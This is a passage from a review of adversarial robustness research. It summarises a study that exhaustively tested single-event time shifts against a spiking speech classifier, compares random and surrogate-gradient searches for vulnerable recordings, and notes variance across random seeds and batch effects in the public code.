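All the attacks above search for harmful changes and can miss some. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, instead tested every change of one very small kind. The network recognises 35 spoken words from events that a model of the inner ear produces. Its input is a grid of counts with 140 frequency features and five-millisecond time bins. Each change moved a single count to the bin before or after, within the same feature. Dikmen ran the network on all 725,070 such changes to 100 recordings.

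The model had classified 84 of the 100 original recordings correctly. For 13 of these, at least one move caused an error, so accuracy under the worst single move is exactly 71%, not just at most 71%. But average accuracy over all moves rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because more moves corrected an error than caused one. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful moves, while another had only one harmful move among 6,941.

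Since the complete answer was known, Dikmen could measure how well different searches find the vulnerable recordings. The table gives the number found out of 13. For the random searches it is the expected number:

| Search | 8,400 trials | 84,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves, spread evenly | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Random moves in the quarter of recordings with the smallest margins | 9.4 | 11.1 |
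| Surrogate gradient towards the second-best class | 7 | 11 |
| Surrogate gradients towards all 34 other classes, with their margins | 8 | 11 |

With 100 trials per recording, the surrogate gradient was no better than chance at finding harmful moves. In two recordings, it ranked more than 4,500 other moves above the first harmful one. Dikmen computed each gradient only once, on the unaltered recording, so an attack that recomputes it after every change could do better. The result still confirms directly that a surrogate gradient can fail to reveal adversarial examples.

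Dikmen also repeated the exercise with two smaller networks that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracies were 72.3% and 72.5%, but one had 5.2 times as many moves that changed its answer as the other, mainly because of four recordings. Because networks of the same design can differ this much, it is risky to compare designs by testing only one network of each, as in the experiment with leak factors above.

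Software can also distort a test. In the public code for the main network, recordings processed in the same batch affected one another's results. Reversing their order within each batch changed 531 of 9,981 answers, so a test that runs an attack in such batches could count some of these changes as successes. Dikmen avoided this by processing each recording alone, and all 13 vulnerable recordings remained vulnerable when the test was repeated on a different processor.
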